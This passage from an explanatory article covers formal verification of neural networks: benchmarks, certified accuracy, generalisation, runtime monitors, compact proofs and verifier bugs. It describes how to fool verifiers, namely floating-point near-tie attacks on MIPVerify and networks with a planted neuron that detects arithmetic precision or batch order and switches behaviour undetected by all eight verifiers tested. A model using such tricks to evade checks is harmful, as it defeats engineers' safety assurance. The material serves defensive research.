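| Artificial "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
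| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When a network has only two inputs, a verifier can cut the input range into many small boxes and calculate bounds for each, so it can settle questions even about a network with tens of millions of weights. With 3,072 inputs, halving each range once would produce 2^3072 boxes, so the verifier has to split on neurons instead. The difficulty then depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons.

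That number depends on how much the inputs may change as well as on the network. VGG-16, an image classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. If the permitted changes are small enough, most neurons in even a very large network stay on or stay off for every permitted input, and the proof is easy.

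The benchmark with generated images reduces the number of inputs in another way. An image generator produces a picture of a vehicle from five numbers, one of which is the vehicle's distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Only the five numbers vary, but they can change the whole picture in a realistic way. The proof covers only pictures that this generator can produce.

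No verifier proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are rounded to −1 or 1 to save memory and energy. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and it is unknown whether the networks are robust in the other nine cases.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise proofs about an image classifier by its *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give this figure for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained to be easy to verify, using one of the newer methods that combine interval bounds with adversarial training. Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

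| Pictures and permitted change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
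| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

A person would hardly notice a change of 2/255. The first network in the table classifies 8,354 of the 10,000 pictures correctly. The verifier proved robustness for 6,604 of these and timed out on 658. For the remaining 1,092, some change of this size makes the network misclassify the picture.

Networks trained to be provably robust are much less accurate. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but the network trained for changes of 2/255 reaches 83.54%. The network trained for changes of 8/255 reaches only 57.19%, and the verifier could prove it robust for only about a third of all the test pictures. These results are far from what a safety-critical system would need, even though the classifier has to choose between just ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries.

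Computing time is a further limit. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, so almost 35 days of computing produced no answer. The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. The wide network for changes of 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its pictures. Nobody can yet tell which of the two is more robust, because the wide network's true figure is 74.61% if all the pictures that timed out for it are robust, while the standard network's cannot exceed 72.62%.

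## Does a proof hold beyond the training data?

A test score predicts a network's failure rate in use only if the inputs come from the same distribution as the test items. A proof that the network satisfies a property for every input in a region doesn't need this assumption, because the failure rate in that region is zero however often each input occurs.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the hand-made turn limiter keeps its output between −3 and 3 for every request from −1,000 to 1,000. If an airline then moved the aircraft from calm routes to stormy ones, the mix of requests would be very different, but the limit would still hold for any request in that range.

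The proof remains useful even if some inputs fall outside the region. If a share q of the inputs in use lies outside it, then

failure rate ≤ q

Amir and colleagues point out that bounds on the inputs cover infinitely many distributions at once. Engineers therefore don't need to know how inputs are distributed within the bounds, but they do need to know how often inputs fall outside them.

When the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can often make q zero by moving any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it, as Zakrzewski did for his fuel gauge. A proof then completely solves the generalisation problem for the stated property, but it doesn't cover properties that nobody stated. This is how Bak and Tran could find collisions in a system whose networks satisfied most of the properties stated for them.

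### Outside the neighbourhood of a known picture

For image networks, the usual region is much smaller. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network finds the runway in one picture as long as no pixel changes by more than 8/255. If the sun comes out and every pixel brightens by 25/255, about a tenth of the full scale, the new picture lies outside the region and the proof does not apply. A picture of another runway also lies outside it, since many of its pixels differ by far more. Geng and colleagues found that small boxes around training pictures of digits did not contain the test pictures, although these came from the same distribution.

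Certified accuracy does not solve this problem, because it is itself a test score and depends on the same-distribution assumption.

Enlarging the box to 25/255 would bring in the brighter picture, but also every picture in which the pixels change independently by up to that amount. The two-pixel classifier, which outputs "cat" when 2a − b is positive, shows how much this matters. For the image a = 0.6, b = 0.5, independent changes of 0.25 can turn the answer into "dog". If both pixels change by the same amount t, however, the score is

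2(0.6 + t) − (0.5 + t) = 0.7 + t

The pixels must stay between 0 and 1, so t can range only from −0.5 to 0.4. The score is always at least 0.2 in that range, so the network outputs "cat" at every possible brightness. This property is also easier to verify than robustness in a box, because only one number varies.

Brightness has a simple formula. Fog and snow do not.

### Proofs about generated pictures

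Engineers can use a second network in place of the missing formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a *generative model* G for each kind of change. It takes a picture x₀ and a few numbers z, and outputs an altered version of the picture. Different values of z might give thin or thick fog. The property for a classifier N is then

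for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ: N(G(x₀, z)) = the correct class

The verifier treats G and N as one large network with z as its input. For each kind of change, Wu and colleagues took 100 pictures that their classifier got right and allowed 20 minutes for each proof. The table shows how many proofs succeeded.

| Pictures | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
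| Handwritten digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | Shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the meaning of a given δ depends on what each generative model has learned. Each row still shows how quickly the guarantee disappears. Slightly slanted digits were mostly safe, but nearly all the proofs failed for stronger slants.

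Proofs also revealed a difference between two networks that testing had missed. The networks, trained by different methods, classified 78.7% and 79.5% of generated slanted digits correctly. But for δ = 0.1, the verifier could prove robustness for 37.0% of the pictures it checked with the first network and 73.8% with the second. A third network did better than both, with 96.5% accuracy and robustness proved for 86.6% of the pictures, but its training had included slanted digits, so its developers had to know in advance that slanting would matter.

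Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as reliable as the generative model. If a proof fails, an engineer can use the counterexample to judge whether the classifier or the generative model is at fault, but a successful proof provides no counterexample to check. If the model learned fog from pictures with an even haze, it may never produce a bank of fog that hides half the runway, and the proof will not cover that case. Even a well-trained model reproduces a real change only approximately, so a careful engineer would also have to prove local robustness around every generated picture.

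Generative models can also keep a verifier away from meaningless inputs. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, wanted a digit classifier to be confident whenever it answered 0 or 9. When they checked this for all possible images, the counterexamples were pictures of random noise. They then used a *flow model*, an invertible network that turns random numbers z into realistic pictures. They designed it so that the most typical pictures, making up any chosen share of the distribution, are exactly those with

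|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d| ≤ r

where r depends on the chosen share. With this restriction, the counterexamples looked like badly written digits.

A user who chooses a share of 99% and obtains a proof can conclude that the property fails for at most 1% of pictures from the distribution the flow model learned. If the distribution shifts, half the pictures might fall outside the region, so the 1% limit depends on the assumption that new pictures come from the same distribution.

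Wu and colleagues proved that a network's answer stays right while a known picture changes. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, did without the known picture. Their network estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marking. They trained a generator to draw the camera image from two numbers, the true distance d and the angle θ of the vehicle, and checked that

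|N(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres

This is a statement about correctness, because the generator's input includes the right answer. The team divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. The verifier proved the property for 55% of them, found counterexamples in 14% and could not settle the rest. Each counterexample included a distance and an angle, so an engineer would know the vehicle position at which the network failed.

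Serrano and colleagues describe their result as correct "modulo the learned decoder", meaning that it holds only for images their generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 pictures from a driving simulator, reduced to 16 × 16 black-and-white pixels. Even at this size, the analysis took 208 hours. In a second experiment, they added gaps in the marking, used a different network and allowed errors of up to 0.5 metres. The verifier proved correctness in 37% of the cells and found counterexamples in 36%.

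The annual verification competition now includes larger problems of this kind. In the taxiing benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, four numbers replace the camera image. Two give the aircraft's position and heading error, and two stand for changes in the surroundings. Nobody can list everything that may change around a taxiway, so the choice of these numbers limits what a proof can cover.

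### Networks that agree about unfamiliar inputs

Serrano and colleagues knew the correct distance for every generated picture. For many tasks, though, engineers know which new inputs to expect but not what the network should output for them. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to choose a network in this situation. They assume that correct answers are similar but that there are many ways to be wrong, and call this the "Karenina hypothesis" after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. Under this assumption, networks that agree on every input in a new region are probably right.

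Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train several networks on the same data with different random seeds, and keep those that do well under familiar conditions.
2. Define the new region by setting a range for each input.
3. For each pair of networks, find the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the region.
4. Give each network a *disagreement score*, the average of its largest differences from the others.
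5. Discard the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate the scores and repeat until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

The third step requires a verifier. It joins the two networks so that they receive the same input x, and then answers the question

is there an x in the region with |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≥ α?

If the answer is yes, the program tries a larger α, and if it is no, a smaller one. Each answer halves the range in which the largest difference can lie.

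Three versions of the turn limiter show how the scores work: the correct hand-made network, one with the weight of −0.99, and one with the extra neuron that switches on above 10. For requests up to 1,000, the correct network differs from the −0.99 network by at most 9.97 and from the extra-neuron network by at most 990. The two faulty networks differ by up to 980.03. The scores are therefore about 500 for the correct network, 495 for the −0.99 network and 985 for the extra-neuron network. The procedure rightly discards the extra-neuron network. The other two then have the same score, 9.97, and the procedure cannot show which is correct.

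Amir and colleagues first tested the method on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), driving a car out of a valley (Mountain Car), and controlling how fast a computer sends data over the internet (Aurora). Their longer 2024 paper added networks that receive ten numbers and have to output the sum of the first two. They ran all the networks under the new conditions to find out which ones actually performed well.

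| Task | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Good networks | Kept | Chance of keeping only good ones at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Platform from −2.4 to 2.4 | Positions from −10 to 10 | 5 of 16 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | Goal nearby, slow start | Goal further up, fast start in the wrong direction | 12 of 16 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | Sending at up to 1.5 times the link's capacity | Up to 8 times | 7 of 16 | 3 | 6.3% |
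| Addition | Numbers from −10 to 10 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 8.3% |

In all four tasks, the method kept only good networks. Random choice would achieve this about once in 60,000 attempts. The Aurora networks that the method discarded also did badly when the team changed the distribution of inputs within the new region, as one would expect if the differences between networks hold across the whole region.

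The addition test was easier than it looks, because the pool contained only the five best and five worst of 50 networks. The method found the best networks available, but none of them could add reliably. The three remaining networks' largest errors rose from below 0.5 under familiar conditions to between 57 and 85 in a sample from the new range.

Faster methods of measuring disagreement were less reliable. When the team replaced the verifier with an adversarial attack that looked for large differences, the attack found the true maximum for only 56 of the 120 pairs in Cartpole, and poor networks remained in the selection. Comparing the networks on 1,000 random inputs also left poor ones in the selection in Mountain Car and in one of the two Aurora experiments. A thorough search was worthwhile here, but it took a lot of computation. Cartpole alone, whose networks have just four inputs, required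 48,000 verifier queries.

### When networks share an error

The Karenina hypothesis is only a tendency. Among the networks that the method discarded, pairs of good Cartpole networks differed by up to 4 on average, compared with 8.44 for pairs of bad ones. In one of the Aurora experiments, the figures were 20.67 and 26.22, so good networks disagreed almost as much as bad ones. Some tasks also have several good solutions, so one network may steer to the left of an obstacle and another to the right. Amir and colleagues accept that their method assumes a single solution.

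Other evidence suggests that the tendency is common. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports tests of how well agreement predicts accuracy on unfamiliar images. On a scale where 1 means that ranking by agreement perfectly matches ranking by accuracy, agreement scored 0.926 for drawings and other renditions of everyday objects, and 0.979 for microscope images of cells. The mathematical argument for using agreement assumes that the networks' stated confidence matches how often they are right. That assumption failed on both sets, and agreement predicted accuracy better on the set where the assumption failed more badly. Since the known theory does not explain this success, engineers cannot use that theory to work out when agreement will mislead them.

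The procedure will give the wrong result when most of the networks make the same mistake. Suppose two of three turn limiters have the weight of −0.99 and the third is correct. The faulty networks agree exactly with each other and differ from the correct one by up to 9.97. They score about 5 and the correct network scores 9.97, so the procedure discards the correct network.

Training networks with different random seeds does little to prevent such errors if they come from the data. The surgical ink in the skin pictures would have helped every network trained on them to classify the training data, so a whole group of networks could give the same wrong answer.

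In each case, the verifier proves only that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than α. If one network is known to be within e of the correct output, the other must be within e + α. Zakrzewski used a certified table in place of the network with known error. Amir and colleagues have only other networks with the same training to compare against, and they state that their method does not guarantee the selected networks are correct.

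### Detecting inputs that no proof covers

All these methods deal with a region that engineers chose in advance. A runtime monitor can check whether each input lies in that region.

When the inputs are a few physical quantities, the monitor only has to compare each value with its limits, and the check is exact. But it cannot detect a wrong value within the limits. If a pilot requests a turn of −2 and a faulty sensor reports 2, the monitor accepts the input and the turn limiter correctly processes the wrong request.

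A controller may also leave the verified region gradually. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that runs a verifier while the system operates. The monitor calculates where the system could be a short time later and checks whether the safety proof still holds there. If not, it starts a fail-safe before the system gets there. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, this took little extra computing. With this method, engineers need to verify only the regions the system approaches. But the monitor needs the satellite's current state as input. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some verified properties cannot be monitored at all, and that a monitor is valid only if the system represents the physical situation correctly.

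A monitor could check exactly whether a picture is within 8/255 of a verified one, but it would reject practically everything the camera recorded. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, therefore defined the region inside the network. They studied a network from Audi that uses pictures of the road to suggest where the car should go next. For each neuron in a late layer, they recorded the lowest and highest values on the training pictures, and then verified only the layers after it. If a neuron's range was −0.1 to 0.6, a value of 0.7 in use would trigger a warning. Ranges alone were often too loose for a proof, so they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

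They trained a small classifier on the same late layer to express the condition "the road bends to the right". They could then prove that when the classifier detects such a bend, the network never suggests steering far to the left, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on.

The first result holds for any picture that passes the monitor, however unfamiliar, as long as the classifier recognises the bend. Cheng and colleagues claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that the road bends to the right and the classifier misses it. Engineers have to estimate γ from examples. Cheng and colleagues took theirs from one stretch of a German motorway, so γ could be larger on another road.

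The monitor also cannot detect anything that the earlier layers have discarded. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train a similar classifier to detect traffic in the next lane, it did little better than chance. The monitor could therefore receive almost the same input from two pictures that differ only in such traffic.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well monitors work on a network that finds runways. They had not verified the network, but monitors like theirs could accompany a proof. One checked that the aircraft was in a normal position for landing. Another compared statistics of each picture, such as brightness and colour saturation, with those of the training pictures. A third compared values near the network's output with those from its correct detections.

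Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated pictures. Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of these failures, but also 39% of the pictures that the network had handled correctly. The error rate on the accepted pictures, which are the ones the system would act on, was 17.7%, only 2.5 percentage points lower than without monitors.

The monitor that used picture statistics detected some kinds of damage very well, and it rejected every picture with heavy noise. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, however, the network failed on 38.6% of pictures, and this monitor caught only about one in six of those failures. The monitor near the output caught only 6% of the failures under heavy noise. It depends on values from the same network, and the noise distorts those too.

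The monitors raise false alarms because the network can handle some unfamiliar pictures correctly. It may also fail on familiar ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that their own monitors interrupt the system too often for safety-critical use. A landing system that ignored four pictures in ten would need another way to find the runway. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting directly whether the system will remain safe, instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

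## Does a proof make up for opacity?

Once a verifier has proved that the hand-made turn limiter stays within 3 degrees per second for every request from −1,000 to 1,000, people can be sure of the limit without knowing what the two hidden neurons do. The same would be true of a network with millions of weights. On this view, opacity stops mattering for a property as soon as someone has proved it.

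The opposing argument is that a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state, and people need to understand a network to think of the right ones. Before anyone knew that the skin-lesion network relied on surgical ink, nobody had a particular reason to ask for a proof that adding ink leaves the diagnosis unchanged. Understanding also helps when a proof fails. The counterexample r = 1,000 shows that the trained turn limiter is faulty, but an engineer has to look at the neurons to find the weight of −0.99 that causes the fault.

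How much opacity matters depends on the task. Bak and Tran found collisions by treating the ACAS Xu networks as tables, without explaining any neurons. They knew what to look for because they understood air traffic. When a network's inputs are physical quantities, engineers can often get the important properties from the task. That is harder with images, where the network may rely on anything in the picture.

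### Proofs that explain a decision

A verifier can also help people understand a network through *formal explanations*. A formal explanation is a set of input features that provably fixes the decision. As long as these features keep their values, the network gives the same answer whatever values the other features take. Saliency maps provide no such guarantee about the pixels they highlight. Smaller formal explanations are more informative.

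Suppose a network advises replacing an engine part whenever 2v + t + n is above 2, where v, t and n are the part's vibration, temperature and noise on scales from 0 to 1. For a part with v = 0.9, t = 0.8 and n = 0.3, the score is 2.9, so the advice is to replace it. To explain this, a program frees one feature at a time and asks the verifier whether the advice could change:

1. With t free, the score is at least 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. The advice holds at any temperature, so t can stay free.
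2. With n free as well, the score can fall to 1.8. The advice could change, so n must stay fixed.
3. With v and t free, the score can fall to 0.3, so v must stay fixed too.

The explanation is that v = 0.9 and n = 0.3 guarantee the advice at any temperature. If the program had freed the noise first, it would have ended with vibration and temperature instead, which guarantee a score of 2.6. One decision can therefore have several formal explanations. Both explanations here include vibration, because noise and temperature alone guarantee a score of only 1.1.

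This procedure always ends with a set in which every feature is necessary, but a different, smaller set may exist, and finding the smallest one can take many more queries. Even this procedure needs 784 queries for a picture of a handwritten digit, and many of them are hard to settle because they let hundreds of pixels vary at once. Restricting each free pixel to a small range makes the proofs easier, but the explanation then holds only within that range.

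A formal explanation could expose a shortcut. If it showed that the ink marks in one picture guaranteed the answer "cancerous" whatever the lesion looked like, a doctor would see the problem. But like a saliency map, the explanation covers only one picture and does not describe how the network combines the features.

### Understanding that shortens a proof

Understanding a network can also make a proof about it much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed this with very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

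The team trained 151 transformers, with different random seeds, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs. The researchers studied the weights and found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 5, 12, 41, 42, therefore, 42 gets about 77% of the attention and 41 gets nearly all the rest.

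The researchers then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the model works.

A shorter proof, called cubic, uses the structure of the model. It relies on the mathematical result that if a model is right about every input that ends in 42 and otherwise contains only 42 and one of the numbers 5, 12 and 41, it must also be right about 5, 12, 41, 42. The program therefore has to check only these simpler inputs. If the largest number is not the last, the simpler inputs may contain three different numbers.

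Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, for example by replacing the full table of attention values with a single pattern that depends on the size of the number. The table below gives averages over the 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" are the quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the model fully, assuming the proof's account of its structure is right.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
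|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Quadratic attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

Shorter proofs generally used more understanding of how the model works but guaranteed less, because the explanation they relied on is only approximately true of the weights. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

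Some of the loss comes from the method of proof. The sub-cubic proof takes the worst case for each part of the calculation separately, even when two parts depend on the same number. For the same reason, interval arithmetic gave the useless bound y ≤ 2 for the two-neuron network. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee would have been 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

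Proofs save much more computation when the inputs are longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

These proofs also test explanations. Any inaccuracy in a neuron's description lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee, whereas an engineer can call the description "roughly right" without knowing how much the inaccuracy matters. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they measure both how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

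The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. When they simplified each of the four tables of weights behind the attention pattern, every simplification caused only a small error. But the proof had to assume the worst combination of these errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so its guarantee was worthless. Random errors mostly cancel out, as random changes to pixels do, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why they cancel. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they do.

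They also acknowledge that their proofs produced no new kind of insight into the models. The models had a single layer and no ReLU neurons. The guarantee is an average over equally likely inputs, so it would have to be recalculated if some inputs were more likely than others. *BlockCert* (2025) proposed extracting mechanisms from individual blocks of already trained transformers and attaching to each one a certificate that a small program can check.

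### The network that actually runs

Engineers who rely on a proof instead of reading the network have to trust that the network they use behaves like the one in the proof, but rounding can make the two differ.

A standard 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25, so the computer rounds it back to 2²⁴. As a result,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Both should equal 1, and with 64-bit numbers both do. Each neuron adds up many terms, so its output can depend on the order of addition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ONNX file format does not specify this order. The software that runs a network may also merge layers to save time or choose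 a different algorithm depending on the workload.

In most networks these differences are tiny and matter only if two classes have almost the same score. An attacker can look for such near-ties, as Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated against MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. Their attack has three steps:

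1. Darken a picture until the verifier can only just prove the network robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find a permitted version of that picture whose two highest scores are almost equal.
3. Repeatedly add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping those that help, until the network misclassifies the picture.

The final picture lies inside the region that the verifier declared safe. Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, running each network in five ways. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 of the 64 that used the calculation method with the largest rounding errors. Developers use that method because it is fast.

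It was harder to get a wrong answer from CROWN without splitting, a less precise verifier. Its bounds were too loose to prove robustness around any of the darkened digits, which were close cases. Jia and Rinard still got a wrong answer from it by designing the network themselves, and they warn that adding a safety margin to a verifier's result does not guarantee that the result is correct.

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a network that reads handwritten digits. The neuron's output shows whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and the rest of the network can change its behaviour based on that output. One version classified 98.11% of test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers.

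Other versions detected the order of addition. On the same graphics processor, with the same software, one scored 0.11% when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time. An engineer who tested it in batches of ten and then used it on single camera images would have had no warning that it would fail.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the switch based on precision and the hardest of the three based on the order of addition. Some of them account for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact result. The exact result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, so bounds around it need not include the 0 that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic produces.

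Engineers can close this gap by fixing the precision and order of every addition and having the verifier calculate its bounds in the same way. This rules out much of the parallel computing that makes networks fast, because it can change the order of additions from run to run. Engineers can instead use networks that calculate with whole numbers, which a computer can add exactly in any order, though this may reduce accuracy.

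### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are also programs, and programs contain bugs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) reports that verifiers often have more than 20,000 lines of code, and that researchers have repeatedly found verifiers that reported false properties as proved.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 1 incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early version of a new verifier. The published totals combine two kinds of failure. A verifier that calls a property false without a valid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, while one that wrongly calls a property proved could let a dangerous network into service.

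They may also be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can identify and penalise a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

Rounding makes even this check difficult. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the conditions exactly. If the network's output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a verifier that claims a proof.

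To catch errors that all the verifiers share, the competition includes problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, much as Sälzer and Lange did in their proof of NP-completeness. Half of the puzzles have a solution, so half of the properties are false. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. A verifier that reports any of these false properties as proved has a bug. A verifier that passes may still have bugs that only other networks trigger.

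### Certificates that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier that reports "proved" usually provides no comparable evidence, but it can be made to output a *proof certificate*, a record of the proof that a separate and much simpler program can check.

For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a certificate that y stays below 1.5 for x from −1 to 1 could consist of one split of the input range and a short calculation for each part.

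- If x ≥ 0, then y − x = 0. Adding y ≥ 1.5 and −x ≥ −1 gives y − x ≥ 0.5, a contradiction.
- If x < 0, then y + x = 0. Adding y ≥ 1.5 and x ≥ −1 gives y + x ≥ 0.5, also a contradiction.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and that the sums are right. In larger problems, the verifier also records a number to multiply each inequality by before adding them. By Farkas' lemma, suitable numbers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The verifier may take hours to find these numbers, but the checker needs only multiplication and addition to check them.

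*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to add such certificates to the verifier Marabou. If rounding has caused a wrong result, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The original checker was written in C++ and also rounded its numbers, so some of the same doubts applied to it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a checker written in Imandra, a programming language that is also a tool for proving things about programs. The new checker uses exact numbers, which makes it more reliable but slower.

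No engineer could read a large network or a certificate for one. But an engineer can read the property and review a small checker, which does not depend on how the verifier found the proof. Certificates are therefore a good way to guard against bugs in verifiers. They don't solve the problem that Jia and Rinard exploited, because a certificate can be correct for a network that uses exact arithmetic while the network that runs on the computer rounds its numbers.

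Certificates can also be extremely large. Counterexamples are always short, but most experts expect that no method can always produce short certificates for true properties. Finding one would settle a major open question in computer science. Verifiers can shrink certificates by leaving out facts that they derived during the search but that the proof does not need. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), this made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification itself took 7% to 20% longer. The competition does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a long-term goal.

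## Does the case extend to large language models?

A *large language model* is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. It is opaque and can fail to generalise, the two problems that led engineers to want proofs. Even circuit tracing explains only a small part of what such a model does, and typing errors alone can lower its accuracy. A language model is also a fixed function once its developers stop changing the weights. Chatbots often pick each word at random, but from probabilities that the network calculates in the same way every time.

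Most of the argument for proof also applies to large language models. The difficulties are stating what a model must do and finding a verifier that can handle it.

### Texts and boxes

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The rest of the network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token.

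An engineer might want to prove that no text of up to ten tokens makes a language model output a certain password. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 such texts. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try them all. They propose translating the model into a *weighted automaton*, a simpler machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a limited number of states. Computer scientists already know how to prove things about such machines. But the translation is approximate and covers only single-layer models. One step also runs the network on every pair of texts up to a chosen length, so the number of texts is still a problem.

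Verifiers that calculate with the weights don't have to try every input, but they need a region of inputs described by inequalities. For images, researchers use a box around a picture, and every point in the box is at least roughly another picture. For text, they draw the box around the text's embeddings. No word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a small box may contain no text except the original. A box large enough to reach other words also contains a huge number of points that no text can produce, and a counterexample at one of those points would matter little.

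### Why attention is hard to bound

Language models are usually *transformers*, which combine information from different tokens through *attention*. For each token, the network gives every token it can attend to a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. With two tokens and scores s₁ and s₂, the first token's weight is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

Suppose the attention scores for two tokens can each vary between −0.5 and 0.5. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens contribute the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, because the weights sum to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two weights separately, so it allows both to be 0.27 or both to be 0.73 and gives a range from 0.54 to 1.46. The scores are also hard to bound tightly, because each is a product of numbers that all depend on the input.

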